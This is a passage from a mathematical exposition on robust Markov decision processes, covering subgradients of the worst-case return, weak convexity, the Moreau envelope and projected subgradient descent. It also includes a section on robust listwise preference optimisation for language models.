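where the last term, divided by the distance ‖π′ − π‖, tends to zero as π′ approaches π. At p = 0.25 the slope −1.50 passes this test, as a gradient always does. At p = 1/2 every slope from −2.98 to +2.98 passes.

Such subgradients exist at every policy. If P is a worst-case model for π, then

Φ(π′) ≥ J_P(π′) = Φ(π) + ⟨∇J_P(π), π′ − π⟩ − o(‖π′ − π‖),

so the gradient of the return under P is a Fréchet subgradient of Φ. Shortly after their remark, Wang and colleagues themselves use Fréchet subgradients to define weak convexity, and their appendix derives a formula for all of them. The disagreement is only about terminology. From here on, "subgradient" means a Fréchet subgradient.

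### All the subgradients at once

Each worst-case model supplies one subgradient, and averaging the inequalities above shows that any weighted average of these gradients is a subgradient too. There are no others:

∂Φ(π) = conv { ∇J_P(π) : P is a worst-case model for π }.

Here ∂Φ(π) is the set of subgradients, and conv is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. Wang et al. and Kitamura et al. both obtain the formula by making the problem convex and then undoing the change.

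1. Each return J_P is ℓ-smooth with the same ℓ, so its gradient can't change fast enough to outweigh the gradient of (ℓ/2)‖π‖². The sum J_P(π) + (ℓ/2)‖π‖² is therefore convex in π.
2. The added term doesn't depend on the model. The maximum of the new functions is Φ(π) + (ℓ/2)‖π‖², and the worst-case models for each policy are the same as before.
3. By the convex version of Danskin's theorem, the subgradients of this maximum are the convex hull of the vectors ∇J_P(π) + ℓπ over the worst-case models. (For a convex function, Fréchet and convex subgradients coincide.)
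4. Adding (ℓ/2)‖π‖² to Φ shifts every subgradient by ℓπ. Subtracting ℓπ from both sides gives the formula.

The convex version in step 3 follows from the directional one. Let F be the convex maximum. Any subgradient g of F at π satisfies ⟨g, u⟩ ≤ F′(π; u) for every direction u, because F rises at least as fast as a linear function that supports it. Suppose g were outside the convex hull. The hull is closed, bounded and convex, so a plane separates it from g, and there is a direction u with ⟨g, u⟩ > ⟨h, u⟩ for every h in the hull. By Danskin's theorem, the largest value of ⟨h, u⟩ is F′(π; u), so ⟨g, u⟩ > F′(π; u), which contradicts the first inequality.

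Even when there are infinitely many worst-case models, every subgradient can be written as a weighted average of at most SA + 1 of the gradients, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, which Kitamura and colleagues use in their proofs.

An average of gradients need not be the gradient under any model in the set. In the two-state example, the slopes at p = 1/2 are −2.98 under P₁ and +2.98 under P₂, the only models in the set. Their average, zero, is a subgradient there.

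### Clarke's generalised gradient

Many papers on nonsmooth optimisation use a different set of slopes, which Francis Clarke introduced in 1975. Clarke's directional derivative is the largest limiting rate of change along u when the starting point may also vary:

Φ°(π; u) = lim sup of [Φ(π′ + tu) − Φ(π′)] / t as π′ tends to π and t falls to 0.

The generalised gradient is the set of all g with ⟨g, u⟩ ≤ Φ°(π; u) for every u. It is never empty for a locally Lipschitz function.

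The function −|x| shows how Clarke's definition differs from Fréchet's. At x = 0, a Fréchet subgradient g would have to satisfy −|x| ≥ gx for small x, up to an error negligible compared with |x|. This requires g ≤ −1 for positive x and g ≥ 1 for negative x, so no Fréchet subgradient exists. Clarke's set contains every number from −1 to 1, because slopes of +1 and −1 both occur arbitrarily close to 0. It therefore contains zero, even though the function has its maximum at x = 0 and a minimisation method should not stop there.

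| Function and point | Convex subgradients | Fréchet subgradients | Clarke's generalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ at p = 0.25 | none | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Φ at p = 1/2 | −1.64 to 1.64 | −2.98 to 2.98 | −2.98 to 2.98 |
| −∣x∣ at x = 0 | none | none | −1 to 1 |

The Fréchet and Clarke sets of Φ are always equal. The upper-bound half of the proof of Danskin's theorem still works if the starting policy varies with n and converges to π, so Φ° can't exceed Φ′. A result about Clarke's gradient therefore carries over to Φ unchanged.

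In the reward version, the planner maximises the worst-case return, which is a minimum over models. Its kinks have the shape of −|x|, and Fréchet subgradients don't exist at them. The simplest remedy is to negate the rewards before applying the theory, which doesn't change the algorithm's steps.

### The procedure

To compute a subgradient of Φ at a policy π:

1. Find a model P in 𝒫 that maximises J_P(π). If several tie, any of them will do.
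2. Hold P fixed, and compute the occupancy measure d and the action values Q of π under P.
3. Return the vector with entries d(s) Q(s,a) / (1−γ).

Suppose the search returns P₁ at p = 1/2 in the two-state example. The expected discounted number of visits to s₀ is 1/0.55 = 1.82, and the action values there are 7.36 for a₁ and 9 for a₂. Multiplying the visits by the action values gives entries of 13.39 and 16.36 for s₀. The slope is the first entry minus the second, or −2.98 before rounding the entries. If the search returns P₂, the two entries swap.

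The worst-case model P can be held fixed when computing the slope, even though it changes with the policy. To see why, suppose P varies smoothly. The chain rule then adds a term for the effect of the changing model on the return. If the model moves one way within 𝒫 when the policy moves along u, it moves the opposite way when the policy moves along −u, so the two first-order effects on the return are equal and opposite. Neither can worsen the return, because P is already the worst case, so both are zero. An automatic differentiation program should therefore treat P as a constant and needn't differentiate through the search that found it.

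Finding the worst-case model usually takes the most computation. It is manageable for finite lists and rectangular sets, but Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* that it is strongly NP-hard for general non-rectangular convex sets. Convergence results that assume access to a worst-case model therefore leave out much of the work. They study a case they call potentially tractable, in which the adversary may change an estimated kernel by a limited total amount, measured by a single norm across all states and actions. The hardness proof doesn't cover this case because it needs sets with many separate linear constraints, and this set has a single constraint on the size of the change. Kumar and colleagues split the set into infinitely many sa-rectangular sets and show that the adversary only needs to consider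 changes that shift the next-state probabilities in the same direction for every state and action, though the size of the shift can differ. Their algorithms beat brute-force search in experiments.

The search also has to find the actual worst model, because one that is only approximately worst can give a useless direction, according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*.

A common way to test gradient code is to compare its output with a finite difference. At a kink, correct code fails this test. In the example, the symmetric difference [Φ(1/2 + h) − Φ(1/2 − h)] / 2h is exactly 0, while the procedure returns −2.98 or +2.98. The test works better at a policy where one model is clearly the worst, with h small enough that the same model is the worst at both evaluation points.

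### Why the step may raise the worst-case return

Any gradient step from the best policy, p = 1/2, raises Φ, however small the step and whichever model's gradient is used. The step lowers the return under that model but raises the return under the other.

Danskin's theorem shows when this happens. Let g be the gradient under the chosen model. Along −g, the worst-case return changes at the rate

Φ′(π; −g) = −min of ⟨∇J_P(π), g⟩ over the worst-case models P.

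For small enough steps, Φ falls if every worst-case model's gradient has a positive inner product with g, and rises if any of these products is negative. The chosen model's gradient is g itself, so its product is ⟨g, g⟩ = ‖g‖², which is positive unless g is zero. The products for the other tied models may be zero or negative.

The step can fail even when the policy is not optimal. Consider the maximum of x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂, which equals x₁ + 2|x₂|. At the origin the two gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their inner product is 1 − 4 = −3. A step of size η against (1, 2) ends at (−η, −2η), where the maximum has risen from 0 to 3η. The origin is not a minimum, because decreasing x₁ alone lowers both functions at rate 1.

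*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a well-known paper on adversarial training, includes a corollary of Danskin's theorem that can fail at a kink. Adversarial training means training a neural network on the worst small changes an adversary can make to its inputs, so the changed input takes the place of the worst-case model. The corollary states that if the gradient g at any single worst case is nonzero, then −g is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The proof applies the theorem in the direction +g and correctly shows that the loss rises there. It then concludes that the loss falls along −g, which is valid for a function with a gradient, but at a kink the loss can rise in both directions.

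*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on one adversarial example, since making a network less sensitive to that example can make it more sensitive to others.

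The corollary is correct wherever the worst case is unique, but near a kink a step against the slope lowers Φ only if it is very small. At p = 0.499, P₁ is the only worst-case model and the slope is −2.97. A step against this slope lowers Φ only if it ends before p = 0.501, where Φ is back at its starting value, so the step size has to be below 0.0007.

If all the worst-case models are known, the direction of steepest descent for Φ is the negative of the shortest vector in the convex hull of their gradients. If that vector is zero, no direction lowers Φ to first order. (This ignores the constraints on the policy, which a program would have to add.) For the function x₁ + 2|x₂| at the origin, the shortest vector is (1, 0), the average of the two gradients, so the step goes straight left. Danskin's Descent Direction, the method of Latorre and colleagues, approximates the steepest direction from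 a finite sample of adversarial examples. But following the steepest direction at every step does not guarantee convergence to an optimum, as Wolfe's example showed.

The plain subgradient step has a different justification: it can bring the iterate closer to better points even while the objective rises. In the example above, the step from the origin to (−η, −2η) raises the function, but it also reduces the distance to (−10, 0), where the value is −10, for any η below 4. For a convex function this always works, because the convex subgradient inequality gives

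⟨g, x − y⟩ ≥ f(x) − f(y) > 0

for any better point y, so a short enough step against g moves x towards y. Since Φ isn't convex, a proof for robust MDPs needs a weaker version of this inequality. Either way, an increase in Φ after one step isn't evidence of a bug.

### Non-zero gradients at a stationary policy

The same arithmetic explains why a program that computes one gradient per step can't recognise a stationary policy at a kink. Because the costs here are never negative, the entries of every subgradient are also non-negative, so the test for stationarity must include the constraint that probabilities sum to one. For the entries of s₀ at p = 1/2, the procedure returns (13.39, 16.36) under P₁ and (16.36, 13.39) under P₂. Following either vector alone would move probability to the action with the smaller entry. Their average is (14.88, 14.88), whose entries are equal, so shifting probability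 between the actions changes nothing to first order. The policy p = 1/2 is therefore stationary, although the slope under each model has size 2.98.

Finding the right weights requires knowing every tied model, and the weights help only if the policy is exactly at the kink. At p = 0.499, the only subgradient is −2.97, even though a stationary policy is 0.001 away in p.

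## Measuring progress with weak convexity and the Moreau envelope

A good measure of progress should be close to zero near a stationary policy, but the slope of Φ at p = 0.499 is not close to zero. The usual measure comes from searching near the current policy for a better one, with a penalty for moving far. It is the distance from the current policy to the best compromise between improvement and penalty. If this distance is very small, the current policy is nearly stationary.

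The minimization that defines the Moreau envelope must have a single solution, so the worst-case return Φ must not bend downwards too sharply. Weak convexity limits this bending, and Φ is weakly convex for every finite MDP with a compact uncertainty set.

### Weak convexity

A function f is ℓ-weakly convex if f(x) + (ℓ/2)‖x‖² is convex. Equivalently, every subgradient g of f at a point x satisfies

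f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨g, y − x⟩ − (ℓ/2)‖y − x‖² for every y.

A convex function lies above its tangent lines, while a weakly convex function need only lie above downward-curving parabolas that touch it, all with the same curvature ℓ.

To see that the two forms are equivalent, let h(x) = f(x) + (ℓ/2)‖x‖². If g is a subgradient of f at x, then g + ℓx is a subgradient of h at x. If h is convex, then h(y) ≥ h(x) + ⟨g + ℓx, y − x⟩, and collecting the quadratic terms on the right-hand side gives the inequality above. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds and f has a subgradient at every point, as Φ does. Then at every point some linear function touches h and never exceeds it, so h is convex. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) prove the equivalence without assuming that subgradients exist everywhere, in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*.

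Adding the inequality to the same inequality with x and y swapped gives a handy test. If v is a subgradient at x and w is one at y, then

⟨v − w, x − y⟩ ≥ −ℓ‖x − y‖².

In one dimension, this means that the slope can fall at a rate of at most ℓ as x increases, but it can rise at any rate and even jump upwards. The kinks of |x| and of Φ at p = 1/2 are therefore allowed. The function −|x| violates the condition for every ℓ, because its slope drops from +1 to −1 at a single point.

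A maximum of ℓ-smooth functions is ℓ-weakly convex. This follows from the derivation of the subgradient formula, since each sum J_P(π) + (ℓ/2)‖π‖² is convex, and so is their maximum over the models, Φ(π) + (ℓ/2)‖π‖². The argument doesn't use rectangularity, and ℓ doesn't depend on the number of models.

Nurminskii introduced weakly convex functions in 1973 and showed that subgradient methods on them have stationary limit points. In 1982 Rockafellar proved that, near any point, a weakly convex function is a maximum of twice differentiable functions over a compact set. This is a local converse of the result about maxima, and it means that worst-case objectives are typical of the class.

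### The constants for tabular policies

For a policy with one probability per state and action, Φ is weakly convex with the smoothness constant of the individual returns, ℓ = 2γA/(1−γ)³, where A is the number of actions. Wang and colleagues take this constant from Agarwal and colleagues and also prove a Lipschitz constant, a bound on the size of the gradient:

The Lipschitz constant is L = √A/(1−γ)². *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two constants, while Kitamura and colleagues round the weak-convexity constant up to 2A/(1−γ)³.

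Differentiating the Bellman equation shows where the powers of 1/(1−γ) come from. Let the policy move in a direction u of length 1, and let V′ and V″ be the first and second derivatives of the value function along u. The first derivative satisfies

V′(s) = Σ_a u(a|s) Q(s,a) + γ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V′(s′).

This is again a Bellman equation, with Σ_a u(a|s) Q(s,a) in place of the cost per step. Costs are at most 1, so Q is at most 1/(1−γ). The entries of u within one state add up to at most √A in absolute value, so the new cost per step is at most √A/(1−γ). Summing it over all future steps, with discounting, multiplies the bound by another 1/(1−γ), which gives L. Differentiating once more gives

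V″(s) = 2γ Σ_a u(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V′(s′) + γ Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V″(s′).

Here the cost per step is at most 2γ√A times the bound on V′, and summing over future steps contributes a third factor of 1/(1−γ), which gives ℓ = 2γA/(1−γ)³. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the effective length of the problem. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, where ℓ for two actions is almost 4 million.

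### How loose the constants are

The general bound of 3,600 for two actions and γ = 0.9 is in policy coordinates, where both action probabilities count towards the distance. When p changes, the two probabilities change by the same amount in opposite directions, so the squared distance is twice the squared change in p, and the bound in terms of p is 7,200.

In the two-state example, the second derivative of Φ in p is at least −9.74 on either side of the kink, and the slope increases at the kink, so Φ is 9.74-weakly convex in p. The general bound on this constant is about 740 times as large.

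Most of this gap comes from taking the maximum. The return under P₁ curves downwards at a rate of 1,620 at p = 1, but P₁ is not the worst-case model there, so this curvature does not appear in Φ. In this example, the proof for the maximum has to allow for the curvature of every return at every policy, including policies where that return is not the worst case. The general formula adds a further factor of about 4.

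The Lipschitz constant is misleading in a different way, since the general bound on the slope in p is 200 but the slope is only 2.98. In policy coordinates, the general bound is 141, which is close to the gradient's norm of 118 at p = 1/2 under either model. Nearly all of that norm comes from components that are equal for both actions in a state, and the projection onto valid policies removes them.

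These differences matter for anyone who sets a step size from theory. In the convergence bound of Davis and Drusvyatskiy, the best constant step size for a run of T steps is

α = √(Δ / (ℓL²T)),

where Δ is an upper bound on how far the starting value lies above the minimum. In the two-state example Δ is at most 0.82. For T = 10,000, the general constants give α = 0.0000005, and at that step size p can't move by more than 0.016 in the entire run. The example's own constants, 9.74 and 2.98, give α = 0.001, which is large enough to reach the kink from any starting point.

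So the formula for ℓ is best read as a proof that a finite constant exists. A step size chosen by experiment will usually work much better than one computed from the formula. Schaipp, Gower and Taylor (2026), in *Step-Size Stability in Stochastic Optimization*, study bounds with one term that falls as the steps get larger and another that, for plain subgradient steps, grows in proportion to the step size. For such a bound, a step size ten times too small is as bad as one ten times too large.

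A run also gives a lower bound on ℓ. For any two visited policies x and y with computed subgradients v and w, the ratio −⟨v − w, x − y⟩ / ‖x − y‖² can't exceed ℓ. In the earlier run with a step size of 0.1, the policies p = 0.620 and p = 0.639 had slopes of +2.08 and +1.98, so ℓ in p is at least about 5. Even the largest ratio over many pairs may be smaller than ℓ, since the sharpest bend may be at policies the run never visited, but it is often a better guide than 7,200.

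### The Moreau envelope

Moreau introduced the envelope in 1965 for convex functions. For the worst-case return and a number λ > 0, it is

Φ_λ(π) = min over policies y of { Φ(y) + ‖π − y‖²/(2λ) }.

The proximal point π̂ is the policy y that attains the minimum. A small λ penalizes distance from π heavily, which keeps π̂ close to π. Because y must be a valid policy, the envelope already includes the constraint on the probabilities.

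For example, the Moreau envelope of |x| is x²/(2λ) for x between −λ and λ, and |x| − λ/2 elsewhere. A parabola replaces the kink at zero, so the slope shrinks steadily to zero as x approaches the minimum.

The properties that follow hold whenever λ is below 1/ℓ. (One lemma in Wang and colleagues prints the condition as λ < ℓ, which should read λ < 1/ℓ.)

Every policy has exactly one proximal point. The function inside the minimum is the sum of Φ(y) + (ℓ/2)‖y‖², which is convex, and a quadratic in y with positive curvature 1/λ − ℓ. It is therefore strongly convex, meaning that it stays convex after we subtract a small multiple of ‖y‖². Such a function has at most one minimiser, and one exists because the set of policies is closed and bounded. For larger λ, a policy can have more than one proximal point. In the two-state example with λ = 0.17, a policy near p = 0.02 has two, at about 0.32 and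 0.50.

The envelope has a gradient everywhere, and

∇Φ_λ(π) = (π − π̂)/λ.

This follows from Danskin's theorem, with the policies y replacing the models and a sign change turning the minimum into a maximum. For fixed y, the gradient of ‖π − y‖²/(2λ) with respect to π is (π − y)/λ. Only π̂ attains the minimum, so the envelope changes at the rate ⟨(π − π̂)/λ, u⟩ along any direction u. The rates along u and −u are opposites, so the envelope has no kink at π.

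The envelope is also smooth, as the descent lemma requires. According to *Equilibrium Invariance, Proximality, and Surrogation* (Xiao and Shanbhag, 2026), its gradient changes by at most 1/λ times the distance moved if λℓ ≤ 1/2, and by at most ℓ/(1 − λℓ) times the distance otherwise. Gradient descent with a constant step size therefore works on Φ_λ, but not on Φ. A gradient step of size λ on Φ_λ from π gives exactly π̂.

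Φ and Φ_λ have the same minimum value and the same minimisers. Choosing y = π shows that Φ_λ(π) ≤ Φ(π), and since the penalty is never negative, Φ_λ can't fall below the minimum of Φ. So a minimiser of Φ also minimises Φ_λ. Conversely, if Φ_λ(π) equals the minimum of Φ, then the penalty at π̂ must be zero, so π̂ = π and π minimises Φ.

The envelope also has the same stationary policies as Φ. Its gradient is zero exactly when π̂ = π. Since the function inside the minimum is convex, this happens exactly when π is stationary for Φ. The envelope therefore smooths out the kinks of Φ but doesn't remove any bad local minima.

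### What a small envelope gradient guarantees

If the envelope gradient at π has norm at most ε, then π̂ lies within λε of π, and Φ(π̂) ≤ Φ(π). It remains to show that π̂ is nearly stationary.

Since π̂ minimises a convex function over a convex set, some subgradient g of Φ at π̂ satisfies

⟨g + (π̂ − π)/λ, π′ − π̂⟩ ≥ 0 for every policy π′.

The second term in the sum is the negative of the envelope gradient, whose norm is at most ε. Hence

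⟨g, π′ − π̂⟩ ≥ −ε‖π′ − π̂‖.

So no permitted change from π̂ lowers the worst-case return faster than ε per unit of distance. Any two policies over S states are at most √(2S) apart, so any first-order decrease under g is at most ε√(2S).

The constraint matters most when the best policy is on the boundary. With P₁ as the only model, p = 1 is optimal. The slope there is still −90, because a higher p would be even better if it were possible. The proximal point of p = 1 is p = 1, so the envelope gradient is zero. At p = 0.999 with λ = 0.0005, the proximal point is also p = 1, and the envelope gradient is −2. Neither policy would count as close to stationary if the envelope were defined without the constraint.

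For a smooth objective, the norm of the envelope gradient agrees up to constant factors with the familiar measure, the length of a projected gradient step divided by the step size. Davis and Drusvyatskiy compare the two at λ = 1/(2ℓ) and step size 1/ℓ, and find that the familiar measure is between 1/4 and about 2.6 times the envelope gradient norm.

### The two-state example

With p as the variable, λ must be below 1/9.74, or about 0.103. With λ = 0.05, the penalty is 10(p − y)². At p = 0.49, moving y from p to 1/2 adds a penalty of only 0.001 and lowers Φ by 0.029. Moving y past 1/2 would raise both Φ and the penalty, so the proximal point is 1/2 and the envelope gradient is (0.49 − 0.50)/0.05 = −0.2.

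| p | Slope of Φ | Proximal point | Envelope gradient | Φ(p) | Φ_λ(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0.049 | −0.99 | 9.000 | 8.978 |
| 0.25 | −1.50 | 0.345 | −1.89 | 8.710 | 8.640 |
| 0.4 | −2.20 | 0.500 | −2.00 | 8.438 | 8.282 |
| 0.45 | −2.54 | 0.500 | −1.00 | 8.319 | 8.207 |
| 0.49 | −2.88 | 0.500 | −0.20 | 8.211 | 8.183 |
| 0.499 | −2.97 | 0.500 | −0.02 | 8.185 | 8.182 |
| 0.5 | kink | 0.500 | 0 | 8.182 | 8.182 |

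For every p within 0.05 × 2.98 = 0.149 of 1/2, the proximal point is the kink at 1/2. In that band the envelope is the parabola 8.182 + 10(p − 1/2)². As p approaches 1/2, the envelope's gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, while the slope of Φ gets steeper.

Outside the band, the proximal point does not reach the kink, and the envelope gradient equals the slope of Φ at the proximal point. For p = 0.25, the proximal point is 0.345, where the slope of Φ is larger than at p, so the envelope gradient at p is also larger than the slope of Φ at p.

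A smaller envelope gradient doesn't always mean a better policy. The gradient's size is 0.99 at p = 0, the worst policy with p < 1/2, and 2.00 at p = 0.4. Only values close to zero are informative. A program that returned the iterate with the smallest envelope gradient would pick p = 0 over p = 0.4, but it would pick any policy within 0.049 of the optimum over either.

### Reading a claim of near-stationarity

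A bound on the envelope gradient means little without the value of λ. At p = 0.49, the envelope gradient is −0.2 for λ = 0.05. Proofs usually take λ = 1/(2ℓ), which for the general constant is 1/14,400 in terms of p. The proximal point is then only 0.0002 away, and the envelope gradient is about −2.88, the same as the slope of Φ. The two differ noticeably only when p is within about 0.0002 of the kink at 1/2. Overestimating ℓ therefore makes the envelope gradient nearly as uninformative as the slope it was meant to replace.

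Deng and Gao (2026) use two tolerances in *A Smooth Approximation Framework for Weakly Convex Optimization*. They require a point within δ of the current one that has a subgradient of norm at most ε, where the subgradient accounts for the constraints. If the Moreau envelope with parameter λ has a gradient of norm ε at the current point, such a point exists with δ = λε. Stating both δ and ε makes results with different λ comparable.

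A rate may refer to the norm of the envelope gradient or to its square, so it helps to check which. A method that brings the squared norm below ε in about 1/ε² steps needs about 1/ε⁴ steps to bring the norm itself below ε.

Near-stationarity at π̂ carries over to the return at π, at least in part. Since Φ changes by at most L per unit of distance,

Φ(π) ≤ Φ(π̂) + Lλε.

Kitamura and colleagues choose λ = (1−γ)³/(4A), which makes Lλ equal to (1−γ)/(4√A), or 0.018 for two actions and γ = 0.9. Returning π instead of π̂ therefore makes almost no difference. But weak convexity doesn't bound how far Φ(π̂) is from the best value, so proving global optimality requires a separate argument.

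### How algorithms use the envelope

Most algorithms never compute the envelope. Projected subgradient descent takes the gradient under a worst-case model, steps against it and projects, without using λ or π̂. Davis and Drusvyatskiy discovered that these steps still reduce the envelope, up to an error proportional to the square of the step size. Their convergence proof tracks Φ_λ instead of Φ. An earlier method ran gradient descent on the envelope and approximated each proximal point with a separate convex solver.

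The function x₁ + 2|x₂| shows why the envelope is the better quantity to track. The subgradient step from the origin to (−η, −2η) raised it by 3η. Its envelope is

x₁ − λ/2 + x₂²/(2λ) for |x₂| ≤ 2λ,

so the same step changes it by −η + 2η²/λ. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the function rises by 0.3 and the envelope falls by 0.08. The step made real progress along x₁, and the rise along x₂ is only the cost of sitting on a kink, which the envelope largely ignores. Once η exceeds λ/2, the envelope rises too.

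One can still compute the envelope gradient at a few saved policies as a check on a finished run:

1. Fix the policy π and choose λ, for instance half the inverse of the largest curvature ratio seen during the run.
2. Minimise Φ(y) + ‖y − π‖²/(2λ) over policies y by projected subgradient descent with shrinking steps. The subgradient is the gradient of the return under a worst-case model for y, plus (y − π)/λ.
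3. Report (π − y)/λ together with λ.

Step 2 is strongly convex if λ is below 1/ℓ, so it has no poor local minima. Since ℓ is only an estimate, it is sensible to start the solver from several policies. If the runs converge to different policies, λ is too large.

Dividing by λ magnifies errors in y. If the solver's final value is within δ of the minimum, then y is within √(2δ/(1/λ − ℓ)) of π̂. In the two-state example with λ = 0.05, an error of one millionth in the value can change the reported gradient by up to 0.009, which is acceptable next to −0.2. With λ = 1/14,400, an error of 0.001 in y would change the result by about 14.

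Showing that a policy is not nearly stationary takes less precision. If the solver finds any y whose penalised value is m below Φ(π), the envelope gradient has norm at least m/(Lλ). At p = 0.4, y = 1/2 gives m = 0.156, so the norm is at least 1.04, compared with its true value of 2.00.

Finding a new worst-case model at each solver step takes the most computation. If that model is only approximately the worst case, the computed penalised values may be too low, and the lower bound above is reliable only if it allows for that error.

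### Softmax and neural policies

Whether a function is weakly convex depends on the choice of variables. Large policies are described by parameters θ rather than by a free probability for each state and action, so we need the worst-case return to be weakly convex in θ.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, a 2020 paper on ordinary MDPs, proves that for a tabular softmax policy, the return under each model is 8/(1−γ)³-smooth in θ. The maximum over models is therefore weakly convex with the same constant, which is 8,000 at γ = 0.9 for any number of actions.

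But a small envelope gradient in θ is weaker evidence of a good policy than a small one in the probabilities. Suppose p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) in the two-state example. At θ = −10, p is 0.00005 and Φ is almost 9, its highest value, but the slope in θ is only −0.00004 because the softmax is so flat there, and the envelope gradient is just as small. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) claims the first global convergence guarantee for softmax policies in robust MDPs. Weak convexity alone can't support such a guarantee, because it doesn't limit how bad a nearly stationary θ can be.

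For other parameterisations, the chain rule gives a sufficient condition for weak convexity. Suppose the Jacobian of the map from θ to the policy (the matrix of its partial derivatives) has size at most B and changes by at most β times the distance moved in θ. Then every return is smooth in θ with constant ℓB² + Lβ, and the worst-case return is weakly convex with the same constant. A neural network with tanh units and a softmax output meets this condition if its weights stay in a bounded set. Without a bound on the weights, there may be no finite B or β, because the layers multiply each other's effects.

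Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z, generally fail the test for weak convexity. A ReLU's slope jumps up at z = 0, but the rest of the network can turn that jump into a drop. In the two-state example with P₁ as the only model, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−max(0, θ))). For negative θ, p is 1/2 and the return is constant. At θ = 0 the slope of the return drops abruptly from 0 to −0.74, so the test fails for every ℓ.

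The envelope then has a point without a gradient as well. However small λ is, θ = −0.37λ has two proximal points, θ itself and one on the falling side of the kink. If the unit had a negative sign in front of it, the network would have an upward kink, which causes no trouble, but training can change that sign.

This failure means that the convergence proofs don't apply, though training may still go well. For objectives that are Lipschitz but not weakly convex, some proofs instead use Goldstein stationarity, which requires a weighted average of subgradients from nearby points to be small. Deng and Gao note that this is a weaker notion. The average can be small even when none of those points is nearly stationary.

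### Robust ranking of language-model responses

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tools in language-model training. Each prompt in the data has K candidate responses and a ranking of them. The rankings may be wrong because annotators disagree or because the reward model that produced them is noisy. The adversary therefore changes the rankings instead of a transition kernel. It can move up to a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to other rankings of the same responses.

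The loss treats a ranking as a sequence of choices, first the best response out of all K, then the best of those left, and so on. Each response has a score, the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under a reference model, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to the exponential of the score. The robust loss is

(1 − ρ) × (loss for the observed ranking) + ρ × (largest loss over all K! rankings).

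Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking lists the K responses from lowest score to highest, so it can be found by sorting instead of searching over all K! orders. The loss has a kink where two scores tie and the worst ranking switches. For K = 2, the slope of the worst-case term with respect to the score difference jumps from −1/2 to +1/2 at the tie.

With a fixed set of candidate lists, they show that the objective is convex, which makes the envelope unnecessary. But in online training the current model generates the candidates, so a change in the parameters also changes which lists appear, and convexity is lost. The online objective is still weakly convex, with constant

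κ = K²B²(8 + log K + 2DB),

where B now bounds the norm of the features that describe a prompt and response, and D bounds the distance of the parameters from those of the reference model. For K = 4 and B = D = 1 this is about 182. Subgradient steps then bring the expected squared norm of the envelope gradient below ε after a number of steps of order 1/ε². For the norm itself this is the usual 1/ε⁴.

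The theorem requires a finite set of possible responses and parameters confined to a ball. It also requires fresh candidates from the current model at each step and a ranking procedure that doesn't depend on the parameters once the candidate list is known. The most restrictive assumption is that the policy is log-linear, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a linear function of fixed features. In a transformer the features change during training, so the theorem doesn't cover the 0.6 and 8 billion parameter Qwen3 models used in the experiments.

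In the fixed-list experiments, the researchers corrupted training rankings and measured the rank correlation with clean ones. When every training ranking had a wrong response at the top, the larger model scored 0.103 with the ordinary listwise loss and 0.146 with the robust loss at radius ρ = 0.05. On clean data, the robust loss scored slightly lower than the ordinary loss (0.347 against 0.362). Increasing the radius to 0.10 reduced the score under severe corruption to 0.076, which is below the ordinary loss's score.

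In the online setting, with four candidates per prompt, the reward model preferred the larger model's responses to the starting model's in 65.6% of cases without robustness, 65.2% with ρ = 0.02, and 71.9% with ρ = 0.05. These results support using a robust loss if it is well tuned, but they measure ranking quality and preference rates, not whether training reached a nearly stationary point.

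## Running projected subgradient descent with an approximate worst case

Each step of projected subgradient descent on Φ needs a worst-case model for the current policy. For most uncertainty sets, an algorithm can only approximate this model. The Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient method (DRPG) of Wang and colleagues uses approximate worst-case models and still reaches a near-stationary policy if the errors shrink fast enough.

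### The algorithm

Choose a starting policy π₀, a number of steps T, step sizes α_t and tolerances ε_t. For t = 0, 1, …, T−1:

1. Find a model P_t in 𝒫 whose return satisfies J_{P_t}(π_t) ≥ Φ(π_t) − ε_t.
2. Compute the gradient g_t = ∇J_{P_t}(π_t), holding P_t fixed.
3. Let π_{t+1} be the policy nearest to π_t − α_t g_t.

Step 1 is called the inner loop because it usually involves an iterative search. Wang and colleagues require each tolerance to be at most γ times the previous one. When all tolerances are zero, the algorithm is the exact method that Kitamura and colleagues analyse. Single-loop methods, which take one step on the model for every step on the policy, need less computation per step but are more prone to oscillation.

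A model with nearly the worst return can still give a useless direction. At p = 0.499 in the two-state example, the return under P₂ is only 0.006 below the return under P₁, so a search with a tolerance of 0.01 may choose P₂. The slope under P₂ is +2.98, but the slope of Φ is −2.97, so the step goes the wrong way.

A gradient step turns the action probabilities in each state into weights y_a, which may be negative or fail to sum to one. Projection replaces these weights with the nearest distribution, separately for each state. This distribution gives action a the probability max(y_a − τ, 0), where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To find τ, the algorithm sorts the weights from largest to smallest and computes (sum of the k largest − 1)/k for each k. It sets τ to the value for the largest k at which the k-th weight exceeds that value. For weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1,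 this gives k = 2 and τ = 0.1, so the probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

Setting negative weights to zero and dividing by the sum gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0 here, which isn't the nearest distribution. The convergence proof relies on projection never increasing the distance between two points, and this method can increase it.

### Why the steps lower the envelope

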